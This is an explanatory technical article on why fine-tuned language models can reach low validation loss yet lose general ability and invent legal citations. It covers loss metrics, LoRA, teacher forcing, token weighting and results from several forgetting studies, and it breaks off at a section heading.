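# Why a fine-tuned model can show low validation loss yet lose general ability and invent citations

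## What fine-tuning changes and what validation loss measures

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on a smaller body of text, usually to suit it to one job, such as answering questions about tenancy law. Developers mostly track fine-tuning by one number, the validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts similar text kept out of training. A low validation loss is good evidence that the model has learned something about that kind of text, but much weaker evidence about anything else the model does. Even for legal answers, the loss can stay low while the model gets section numbers wrong.

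Suppose a developer collects 5,000 questions and answers on housing law, holds out 500 for validation and fine-tunes an open model on the rest. The validation loss falls for a few hours and then levels off, and sample answers read as if a lawyer wrote them. Within a week of release, users complain. Some found that the model had cited section 214(3) of an act that has no section 214. Others asked it to add up their rent arrears and got the wrong total, although the base model had done similar sums correctly. The developer checks the training logs and finds no problem, because the validation loss fell as expected.

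### Next-token training, SFT and LoRA

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the original training, developers run this prediction over an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's abilities with grammar, arithmetic, code and statutes all end up in the same set of weights.

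Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to different text. The developer supplies questions with example answers, and training raises the probability of each answer token, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. It treats facts and phrasing alike, raising the probability of a section number in the same way as that of the polite sentence after it. It also does not protect abilities that the examples never exercise. If a change in the weights makes tenancy answers more probable and long division worse, the training loss reflects only the improvement.

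Many developers use a cheaper form of fine-tuning, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, the model then computes with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the addition. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, which is less than 1% of that. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, used rank 16 to tune two open models on German statutes, and each run took nine or ten hours on a single graphics processor.

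A model can forget even when its original weights $W$ are frozen, because its answers come from $W'$, and a small addition can spoil an ability that $W$ alone supports. Removing the added matrices restores the base model exactly but also removes the legal training. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study of forgetting in models tuned on legal and medical text, found that higher LoRA ranks gave better legal performance but more forgetting than lower ranks.

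### Cross-entropy, perplexity and early stopping

Before training, the developer divides the examples into three sets. The training set is used to adjust the model's weights. The developer checks the model against the validation set during training to choose settings and decide when to stop, but doesn't use that set to adjust the weights. The test set is kept until the end because when a developer picks the best of many versions by one score, that score tends to overstate how well the chosen version performs. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), a paper on citing Ontario tenancy law, calls its own headline result optimistically biased because the final configuration was chosen using the same 27 questions that produced the result.

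The validation loss is usually the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens. If the validation answers contain $N$ tokens in all, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the correct token at position $t$, $q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ are the correct answer tokens before $y_t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability assigned by a model with weights $\theta$. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

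Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Either number can be calculated from the other, so reporting a low perplexity alongside a low loss adds no further evidence.

$L$ is an average over every token, and most tokens in a legal answer are ordinary prose, so a few badly predicted digits barely change it. When $L$ is computed, the housing-law model receives the correct earlier tokens at each position, even where it would have written something different, so it never has to write a whole answer itself. When it answers a user, it predicts each token from the text it has already written, so after a wrong section number, every later token is based on text that contains the error.

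Early stopping uses this loss to decide when training ends. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), the experimenters taught models a made-up verb, "blorked", from ten active sentence templates. They stopped training when 30 weight updates had passed without a lower validation loss, and kept the best version up to then. They validated on passive versions of the same sentences. This is a sensible test of whether a model can use the new verb in a new construction, but it would not detect the loss of other abilities. The paper raises this concern and describes a loss that, unlike plain cross-entropy, includes a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model's probabilities move away from the base model's.

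### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples at the expense of learning patterns that hold more widely. The usual sign is that training loss keeps falling while validation loss reaches a low point and then climbs. Early stopping is a method for limiting overfitting.

In the housing-law case, the validation loss never rises. The model has learned the patterns of its training material, and the form of a citation (the name of the act, "s.", a number, a subsection in brackets) is among the easiest to learn. The model fails on tasks that the validation set leaves out, and on a few tokens that have little effect on the average loss. Early stopping would therefore select the version that users complain about.

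Fine-tuning can also fail in ways that are easy to detect. Bashir and colleagues tried two sets of training questions, and after training on the simpler set, their Llama model's score on open questions about legal documents fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. Any reasonable legal test would detect this drop. The housing-law model's failure is harder to detect because the measurement its developer relied on improved.

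### Random splits and held-out statutes

How much a developer can learn from validation loss depends on how they split the examples. The simplest method is to hold back some of the questions at random. This is a weak test in law because one provision can give rise to many questions, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the validation set.

Section 857 of the German Civil Code makes possession pass to the heir. Bashir and colleagues show several questions written from that provision. One asks what happens to a dead person's possession, another asks whether a sole heir must wait for court proceedings before he can access his brother's belongings, and a third describes an acquaintance who removes valuables from a dead tenant's flat before the heir arrives. Every answer cites § 857. A random split could easily put two of these questions into training and the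 third into validation, where a model that had memorised the link between inheritance, possession and § 857 would get a low loss. Memorising would then lower both training and validation loss, and the rise in validation loss that normally indicates overfitting might come late or not at all.

To prevent this, Bashir and colleagues kept all the questions from a given section in the same split. Asaria and colleagues did this for only some of their questions. They had a language model write 2,148 question-and-citation pairs from the Ontario statute and its regulation, and used 1,473 for training. Another 345 formed a test set, which was filtered for near-duplicate wording. The remaining 330 came from sections not included in the training data.

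A stricter split would hold out whole statutes, so that training contained nothing from, say, the Criminal Code. This tests whether what the model learned helps it with unfamiliar law, but it is not always the better choice. A model that has never trained on a statute can get its section numbers only from the base model's memory or by guessing, so a high loss there may mean only that the developer withheld the facts. For a tool that will answer rephrased questions about one fixed act, a random split is closer to actual use, provided the developer removes near-duplicates. However the developer divides the legal questions, the validation set will not test arithmetic.

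### Fabricated and misattributed citations

A fabricated citation refers to a statute, section or case that does not exist. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test of models on Saudi and European data protection law, gives the example of Article 57 of the Saudi law, which has fewer than 57 articles. A misattributed citation refers to a real provision or case that does not govern or support the point. An example would be if a model answered the German heir's question with § 1362 of the Civil Code, which is about a creditor's claim on goods in a married couple's possession.

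Published error rates do not always follow this distinction. The Saudi study calls a nonexistent article an "invention" and counts a real but wrong article as a "fabrication", so its fabrication rate cannot be compared with a count of citations to nonexistent articles.

Fabricated citations are fairly easy to count when a complete list of the law is available. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, checks each cited section against a collection of statutes. It found 19,815 hallucinated citations across 33 models. Of these, 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book, and two models from the Nemotron family produced most of them. The other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. This kind of check misses misattributed citations because the cited provision exists, so someone has to read it to find the error. Software does not yet do this reliably. *Who Checks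 the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors, and misrepresented content was the hardest type of error for every system to detect.

Errors of both kinds already reach the courts. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the count at 2,334 in November 2026. In the best-known entry, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that included at least six nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT. Cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but *Who Checks the Citations?* found no consistent decline in citation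 errors across eight generations of ChatGPT, so the cause remains open. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the filers most often used mainstream chatbots, but the records behind that are limited. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026 and found a named tool in only 117 of them, with ChatGPT the most common. The database therefore shows the consequences of fabricated citations, but it can't show how often any model fabricates them, least of all a fine-tuned one, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

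### What researchers have measured together

The ideal evidence would be a study that tracks validation loss, general ability (performance on tasks outside the fine-tuning domain) and fabricated citations in the same fine-tuned model. A short search of papers published since 2025 found no such study.

The closest evidence comes from Thede and colleagues, who tuned seven models on mixtures that included legal or medical text, then tested a wide range of general abilities, including how accurately the models attributed answers to sources. After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, citation scores fell by 4.6% to 8.2%, depending on the model family. But the prompts in those tests included the source documents. Crediting the wrong paragraph of a supplied document is a different mistake from inventing a statute, and the two may have different causes.

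Other studies pair different measurements. *InstructReplay* (2026) compares the facts a model learns in fine-tuning with its declines on five general benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a model that reached 83.5% accuracy on its target task after standard SFT, while its accuracy at picking out the hallucinated answer from a pair fell by 9.8 points. This result is suggestive, but recognising a false answer beside a true one is easier than never writing a false one. *NitiBench+* counts invented citations directly and tests a legally tuned model alongside its base model. Evidence for the whole failure has to come from several experiments on different models, and any link between a particular loss curve and a particular invented statute is partly an inference.

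## One legal answer scored token by token

The average loss on an answer can fall while its citation stays wrong, as this constructed example shows. The numbers are round and don't come from a real model. A tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, and the reference answer in the validation set has 400 tokens. Six of them identify the statute and section, and the other 394 are ordinary legal prose, including the word "section" itself.

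Costs are in nats, the unit of negative log-probability when the logarithm is natural. Before tuning, each prose token costs 0.90 nats, so the model gives the correct token a probability of about 41%. Each citation token costs 3.0 nats, a probability of about 5%. The mean is

$$\frac{394 \times 0.90 + 6 \times 3.0}{400} = \frac{372.6}{400} = 0.93$$

Tuning lowers the cost of a prose token to 0.40 nats (67%) and leaves the six citation tokens where they were:

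$$\frac{394 \times 0.40 + 6 \times 3.0}{400} = \frac{175.6}{400} = 0.44$$

The loss has more than halved, but the model has learned nothing about which section applies. A model that learned the six citation tokens perfectly and nothing else would have a mean loss of 354.6/400, or 0.89, barely better than the base model's. A developer choosing by validation loss would therefore pick the first model, which never learned the citation.

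Tuning can even make the model worse at predicting the citation. If the loss on each of the six citation tokens rises to 4.6 nats, which means a 1% chance of the correct token, the mean loss is still only 0.46 nats.

| Version of the model | Each prose token | Each citation token | Mean over 400 tokens | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.93 | 1.95 |
| Prose learned, citation unchanged | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.44 | 1.70 |
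| Citation learned, prose unchanged | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Prose learned, citation worse | 0.40 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 2.50 |

The last column is the midpoint between the average for the prose tokens and the average for the citation tokens. The model that learned the citation ranks first on this measure, and the model whose citation got worse ranks last, below the base model.

Lower loss on the prose tokens reduced the total loss by 197 nats, so the loss on each of the six citation tokens could rise by almost 33 nats before the mean returned to 0.93. Each correct citation token would then have a probability below one in a quadrillion. Even at the unchanged 3.0 nats per token, the six losses add up to 18 nats, so a model that sampled each token from its own probabilities would write the full citation correctly about once in 66 million attempts.

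The scores for the six tokens could realistically stay the same, because section numbers are close to arbitrary. Learning that section 48 covers notice does not help a model work out which section covers deposits.

A fall in citation performance is also realistic. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, tuned two open models on American housing law and tested them on states they had left out of training. After ordinary SFT, Qwen3.5-9B-Base ranked the correct citation above nine real alternatives 58% of the time, down from 75% before tuning. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 71%.

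### Small groups of tokens in real training data

The average loss can also hide how a model does on tokens other than the citation. In Heimann and Jacob's corpus, each answer is a "Yes" or "No" followed by a reference, so citations take up 81.4% of the tokens and the yes or no only 5.1%. For the states in the training data, SFT raised the Qwen model's citation ranking from 58% to 99%. But its ability to separate the "Yes" states from the "No" states rose only from 0.56 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When answers, citations and prose each had an equal share of the loss, that score reached 0.76 and citation ranking was 98%. When only the yes or no counted toward the loss, the score was 0.77, but citation ranking dropped to 38%, well below the untuned model. The share of the loss that a group of tokens receives therefore affects both what the model learns and what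 the developer can see.

Their citations averaged 16 tokens, not six. With 16 citation tokens in the constructed answer, the loss would still fall from 0.98 to 0.50 even if the model learned nothing about the citation.

Heimann and Jacob also found a pattern in computer code that closely matches the constructed example. Keywords, the reserved words of a programming language, made up under 1% of the tokens in their test documents. The untuned Qwen model's loss on keywords was 2.83 nats per token, against 0.08 to 0.64 for every other kind of token. Giving each kind equal weight in training improved the average loss across kinds by 19.2% compared with SFT, but the ordinary average over all tokens hardly changed. Medical text has the same imbalance. In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a study of generated X-ray reports, template and grammar tokens account for most of the standard training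 loss.

Equal weighting is still a sensible default. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, notes that it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, so it is the right choice if every token matters equally. It also lets rare tokens influence training. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) explains that the push towards a token grows as the model's probability for it shrinks. For cross-entropy, the push on the correct token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. In the constructed answer, that is 0.95 for a citation token and 0.33 for a prose token after tuning. The six citation tokens are 1.5% of the answer but supply about 4% of the total push. A model can therefore memorise the section numbers it trains on, even though the average loss is a poor measure of whether it has.

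An average does not always hide a few bad tokens. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that a small number of extreme values can dominate the perplexity of code. The same would happen in the legal answer if the loss on the prose were close to zero. At 0.05 nats per prose token, the six citation tokens at 3.0 nats would account for nearly half the total loss, and raising them to 4.6 would increase the mean by a quarter. The average hides the citation only when the prose has substantial loss, which it usually does because legal advice can be phrased in many acceptable ways.

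### Certainty about form and certainty about content

A tuned model rarely leaves out the section number because it has learned to write the words that lead up to one. Suppose, again as a constructed case, that at a point where a citation could begin, the base model gives the word "section" a probability of 41% and spreads the rest over other continuations, such as advice to check the local rules. Every training answer has a citation at this point, so tuning raises "section" to 99%, and a number has to follow. If the model can only narrow the number down to 20 equally likely candidates, the correct one has a probability of 5%, which gives a loss of $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats.

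Over 100 answers, the base model would write about 39 wrong section numbers and 2 right ones. The tuned model would write about 94 wrong and 5 right. Tuning has not changed how likely the model is to get the number right once it writes "section", but it now makes more than twice as many false citations. Validation loss still falls because "section" was the correct next word.

After fine-tuning, the model assigns high probability to a citation appearing here in the usual format, but not to any one section number. A number chosen at 5% probability looks the same to the reader as one chosen at 99%, and the sentence around it is just as fluent. Training on answers that always supply a number also leaves very little probability for a statement that the model can't identify the section.

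The loss mixes the two kinds of certainty. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty in a model's output: which claim to make next, which words to use, and the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact is useful for fact-checking. A model split between "must" and "is required to" has a higher loss even though the choice is harmless, and fine-tuning on one firm's house style removes much of that extra loss. In the constructed answer, this reduction could account for the whole fall from 0.93 to 0.44.

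General models show a similar gap between form and content when they write academic references. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references in a fixed, machine-readable format. Claude 4, a model from 2025, kept to the format every time, but 22% of its 28,800 citations were invalid. DeepSeek had the lowest rate of invalid citations, at 14%. These figures illustrate the gap but don't measure it for a legal model, because the models tested were not tuned on law and a correct file format is easier to produce than a plausible statute reference.

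Heimann and Jacob tested the point more directly by using software that forced a tuned model to write well-formed citations. This should have helped if the model had learned the right citations and was only garbling them, but it scored 0.560 with the constraint and 0.580 without it. They concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. The test was small, with 150 questions and one training run, but it gives no sign that enforcing the format would make the content more accurate.

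### Teacher forcing

Validation always gives the model the correct earlier tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing, so the loss also doesn't measure what happens after a mistake. Suppose the correct reference in the constructed answer is section 48(1), but the model gives 32 the highest probability for the number. During validation, the scoring software records the loss on "48", then supplies "48" in place of the model's prediction before scoring "(1)". The sentence explaining the rule therefore follows the right section number. If the answer mentions section 48 again at the end, the model can copy the number from the earlier text, so the second mention adds almost nothing to the loss.

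When a real tenant asks, no one supplies the "48". The model writes "section 32", explains what section 32 requires, and may repeat the number in its closing advice. The tenant gets a consistent paragraph based on one wrong guess. Validation counted that guess as a single high-loss token, and the later mention lowered the average loss on the citation tokens.

Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on how much damage it can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error per token when the earlier text is correct, and let $T$ be the length of the answer. When the model writes by itself, its total excess error $R$ satisfies

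$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon$$

For a 400-token answer, the lower limit is $400\epsilon$, where errors do not build on each other, and the upper limit is $160{,}000\epsilon$, where each mistake spoils everything after it. Validation loss estimates $\epsilon$ (up to a constant), so a developer can't use it alone to determine where in that range the model's real answers fall.

Arora and colleagues tested a small version of GPT-2 on prompts from Wikipedia. When the model always took its most probable next token, it made 61% more error than it would have made if its errors had not built up. When it chose tokens with considerable randomness, the excess fell to 25%. Both figures came from the same weights, so the perplexity was identical. GPT-2 is now very old, and researchers already disputed the importance of exposure bias at the time. Arora and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who had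 found that language models can recover from their own errors.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Adding numbers over 100 turns is very different from writing a paragraph of legal advice, but a modest open model tuned to answer immediately has more in common with the models that did show the effect.

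Heimann and Jacob tested models on ranking candidate citations, each scored by teacher forcing, and on writing citations themselves. On the states in the training data, models after SFT ranked the correct citation above nine alternatives about 99% of the time. When models tuned with ordinary SFT had to write the citation, they produced an exact match on 36% of questions.

Accumulated errors don't explain all of that gap, since choosing among ten candidates is easier than producing one from nothing. In another test, they altered real statutes to contain values no state uses, such as a notice period of 37 days, and trained models on the altered text. After SFT, the Qwen model preferred the taught value to the original in 91% of cases. Given the same correct text up to the value and asked to continue, it wrote the taught value within 60 characters in under 5% of cases. The model had no earlier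 mistake to build on, but the taught value now had to be chosen over every other possible continuation instead of a single alternative.

### The term that training and validation leave out

Mean loss on legal answers covers only part of what the developer wants. Write the whole aim as

$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{domain}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the loss on legal answers, $L_{\text{general}}$ is the loss on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about the rest. SFT minimises $L_{\text{domain}}$ on the training answers. Validation estimates $L_{\text{domain}}$ on held-out answers. $L_{\text{general}}$ appears in neither, so the developer is in effect working with $\lambda = 0$.

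A small training step changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_{\text{domain}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The effect on general ability is then approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{general}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{domain}}$$

The legal training improves general ability if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposing directions. The training and validation curves can look the same in both cases. In the constructed example, a model with a validation loss of 0.44 could be better than before at adding up rent arrears, or no longer able to do it.

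Heimann and Jacob saw both outcomes when they measured how often models refused harmful requests, a behaviour their training data never mentioned. They tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 school maths problems. Its maths accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, but its refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 81%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, tuned on the same kind of problems, still refused 97.8% of harmful requests. A developer who checked only maths scores would have missed the Qwen model's drop in refusals.

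A penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities directly constrains the model only on the text used to compute it. Heimann and Jacob added such a penalty on every token of their legal answers, which restrained the model on legal text but did not directly check arithmetic. Results were mixed even for citations from states outside the training data. Compared with plain SFT, the correct citation came first more often for Qwen (63% against 58%) and less often for Llama (67% against 71%). A developer has to include some general text to put $L_{\text{general}}$ into the objective.

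### Scoring the citation directly

The simplest fix is to report the loss on the citation tokens alone. In the constructed example, this loss is 3.0 before tuning, 3.0 after the model learns only prose, 0 for the model that learned the citation and 4.6 for the one that got worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a similar measure for long documents, LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant context and tracks performance better than ordinary perplexity does. But the choice of tokens has to suit the task. LongPPL was a worse guide than ordinary perplexity in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which studied much shorter texts.

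Citation loss can still be low when the model predicts the digits badly, because it also averages over boilerplate. Suppose a reference has 16 tokens, of which 13 (the name of the act, punctuation, brackets) have a loss of 0.05 nats each and three digits have a loss of 3.0 each. The average is 0.60, which looks respectable for a reference the model would almost never get right. Scoring only the digits of the first mention fixes this and also excludes later mentions, which are easy to copy. The score still relies on teacher forcing, so it can't show what the model would write for a tenant.

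Exact match on generated citations deals with that. The model writes a complete answer, software extracts the citation, and the developer counts how often it is the right one. This is much closer to what users experience, but it has faults of its own:

- It marks "s 48(1)" wrong when the reference answer has "section 48(1)", unless the software converts both to a standard form.
- It rejects a second provision that also supports the point.
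- It gives the same zero to a fabricated citation, a misattributed one and an answer with no citation, although these carry very different risks for the tenant.
- It accepts the right section number followed by a false account of what the section requires.

Exact match also needs a fair number of questions. Heimann and Jacob's best method reached 41% on their 150 questions against 36% for SFT, but each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. A developer has reason to track citation loss as well, because it is less coarse. It falls when the probability of the correct token rises from 5% to 20%, even if the model still writes the wrong one.

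Both scores are still part of $L_{\text{domain}}$. To check the model's arithmetic, the developer has to test it on the same sums before and after tuning.

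## How much general ability fine-tuning removes

Researchers who ran the same tests before and after fine-tuning have found anything from a slight gain in general ability to a loss of more than 30 percentage points. Much of this spread comes from the training settings, mainly the learning rate (the step size $\eta$ in the formulas above), and some comes from the choice of tests. When training runs use different learning rates, their loss on the fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how much general ability each model has lost.

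### Forgetting and fine-tuning loss

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) tried to find a law relating forgetting to learning. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, a 2023 Meta model, using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. Some runs used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and others used news articles newer than the model. Each run made 260 weight updates, with 32 examples per update.

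He measured forgetting on Wikipedia text by calculating the tuned model's cross-entropy against the word the base model predicted, rather than the actual next word. He chose this measure because accuracy can hide large changes. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the base model on only 67.2% of them. It had changed nearly a third of its answers, and the new right ones almost cancelled out the new wrong ones.

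Forgetting $L_f$ rose in nearly a straight line as the fine-tuning loss $L_{ft}$ fell:

$$L_f \approx 2.05 - 1.73\,L_{ft} \quad \text{(OpenOrca)}$$

$$L_f \approx 3.13 - 1.06\,L_{ft} \quad \text{(news)}$$

Each reduction of 0.1 nats in the fine-tuning loss therefore came with about 0.17 nats of extra forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news. The lines accounted for 94.5% and 97.4% of the variance. The fine-tuning loss itself followed a shifted power law in the number of trained parameters $P$ and the number of updates $N$:

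$$L_{ft}(P,N) = c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho} + s$$

The other letters are fitted constants. More parameters or more updates lowered the loss, with diminishing returns, and increased forgetting in the same pattern. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor a smaller LoRA rank avoids forgetting, because each reduces it only by giving up some of the fine-tuning. If he was right, the housing-law developer's model was forgetting more as its loss fell.

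His measure counts every change from the base model, including harmless rewording. But some of the changes mattered, because the tuned models refused fewer harmful requests. The base model refused 32 of 50, the rank-8 model tuned on news refused 24, and the one tuned on OpenOrca refused 16.

The straight lines also come from runs that differed in rank and length. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) varied the learning rate instead, on four models of about a billion parameters each. All four lost some general ability, but when two runs of the same model reached the same training loss, the one with the higher learning rate had lost more, scoring lower on six general tasks.

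Rofin and colleagues traced this to individual updates by measuring how far each one rotated the model's internal representations away from the base model's. Doubling the size of an update roughly doubled the rotation but less than doubled the fall in loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small update cuts the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by one degree, while an update twice as large cuts the loss by 0.15 and rotates them by two degrees. Cutting the loss by 0.30 then takes either three small updates, which rotate the representations by three degrees in total, or two large ones, which rotate them by four. The model trained with large updates reaches the same loss but ends up further from the base model.

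### Why the damage can come early

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* puts a ceiling on the harm that a single update can do. Let $L_B$ be the loss on the batch, the group of examples used for that update. Then the loss on general text can rise by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_B} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_B$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. At a small learning rate the second term hardly matters, so the ceiling is roughly the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss.

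The proof first bounds the rise in average loss on general text by the largest change in log-probability that the update causes anywhere in that text. For a small update, this change is at most proportional to the distance the weights move, which is $\eta$ times the length of the gradient. The gradient's length depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that gap by the square root of the loss. A batch that the model predicts badly can therefore produce a long gradient, which can disrupt other abilities that depend on the same weights.

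At the same learning rate, a batch loss of 4 nats allows four times as much forgetting per update as a loss of 0.25. Developers commonly raise the learning rate over a short warm-up and then lower it for the rest of the run, so the rate and the loss both tend to be high soon after the start. The difference in loss can have a smaller effect, as in the constructed legal answer, where the loss fell from 0.93 to 0.44 and the ceiling on forgetting per update was only about 1.45 times as high at the start as at the end.

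Forgetting accumulates over all updates. A low final loss means that the last updates could do little harm, but the first hundred may already have done a lot. Rofin and colleagues saw this pattern in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its representations rotated fastest in the first updates, and runs at different learning rates separated at that point, while their losses stayed similar. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, also found that severe forgetting began early in training, and concluded that fewer passes through the data would not have prevented it. Early stopping would come too late because it only cuts updates from the end of a run.

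The ceiling can't predict how much a given model will forget, because the actual forgetting can be far below it. An update can even improve general ability if the two gradients point in similar directions. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the paper's experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update.

Those experiments support the general idea. The researchers set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the loss, so the model took smaller steps on batches it predicted badly. They trained Qwen3-4B on biographies of fictional authors. With ordinary SFT, it answered 83.5% of questions about the authors and lost an average of 9.6 points across four general benchmarks. With the new schedule, it answered 83.3% and gained 0.1 points. Over six combinations of model and task, the combined drop in general benchmark scores shrank from 61.9 points to 3.9. But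 the researchers chose the settings for ordinary SFT by its score on the new task alone, and Joshi and colleagues found that this can select settings that cause a lot of forgetting. A more careful choice might have reduced the 9.6-point drop.

### A 33-point loss and a 1-point loss

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how bad forgetting is. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models, eight tuned on mathematical reasoning and eight on coding. The researchers trained the other three themselves to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The tuned models were much better at the tasks they were tuned for (the maths models, for example, went from 11.3% to 56.0% on a 2024 competition paper), but their general ability scores fell by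 33.2 points on average.

That figure is the mean of 11 scores, and the nutrition models had the two largest falls. Before tuning, they recognised when a request had nothing to do with food 98.8% of the time, but afterwards only 22.6% of the time. The paper shows one tuned model giving a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". When users described meals in other languages, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. Without these two scores, the average fall is still 23.7 points. The coding models' accuracy at answering questions in a conversation fell from 95.9% to 62.2%.

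Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed much less general ability. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, software tool use and American bar exam questions. For each task they tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, then measured general ability as the average score across nine categories, including maths, code, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. They also repeated an experiment in which other researchers had reported severe forgetting after training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

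| Model and task | How the settings were chosen | Gain on the task (points) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | Best chemistry score | +36.8 | −8.5 |
| Qwen, chemistry | Best total of both | +34.6 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, tool use | Best total of both | +28.5 | −2.8 |
| Qwen, bar exam | Best total of both | +23.3 | −9.9 |
| Llama, MMLU | Following the earlier experiment | +9.3 | −33.0 |
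| Llama, MMLU | One-fifth of that learning rate, smaller batch | +12.1 | +0.55 |

In the two Llama runs, the same model learned the same task by the same method, but one run lost 33 points of general ability, while the other lost none and learned the task better. The chemistry runs are closer to the choice a developer normally faces. In those runs, gaining the last 2.2 points on chemistry meant losing another 7.1 points elsewhere.

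Bar-exam training was an exception to this pattern, because no combination of settings kept both the legal gain and the general ability. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss of general ability to two points, the gain on the bar exam fell from 23.3 points to 7.3. They don't explain why law was harder. The bar exam may call for more memorising, since many test questions were rewordings of training questions, and memorising may require larger changes to the weights.

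Earlier work supports this. According to Joshi and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a smaller learning rate can reduce the damage while keeping comparable performance on the new task. The experiment on invented authors also tried Lin's small learning rate. The loss in general ability shrank from 9.6 points to 1.5, but the model answered only 65.8% of the questions about the authors, against 83.5% with ordinary SFT and 53.5% before any training, so it kept about two-fifths of the gain. The authors were fictional, so the base model could not have known anything about them. A low learning rate may be enough to bring out or redirect what a model can nearly do already, but too low to teach it many new facts in the same number of passes. This would explain why training on chemistry removed little general ability and training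 on the bar exam removed more, although no one has tested the explanation directly. A legal developer who wants the model to memorise section numbers will probably see the larger loss.

### Which tests show the loss

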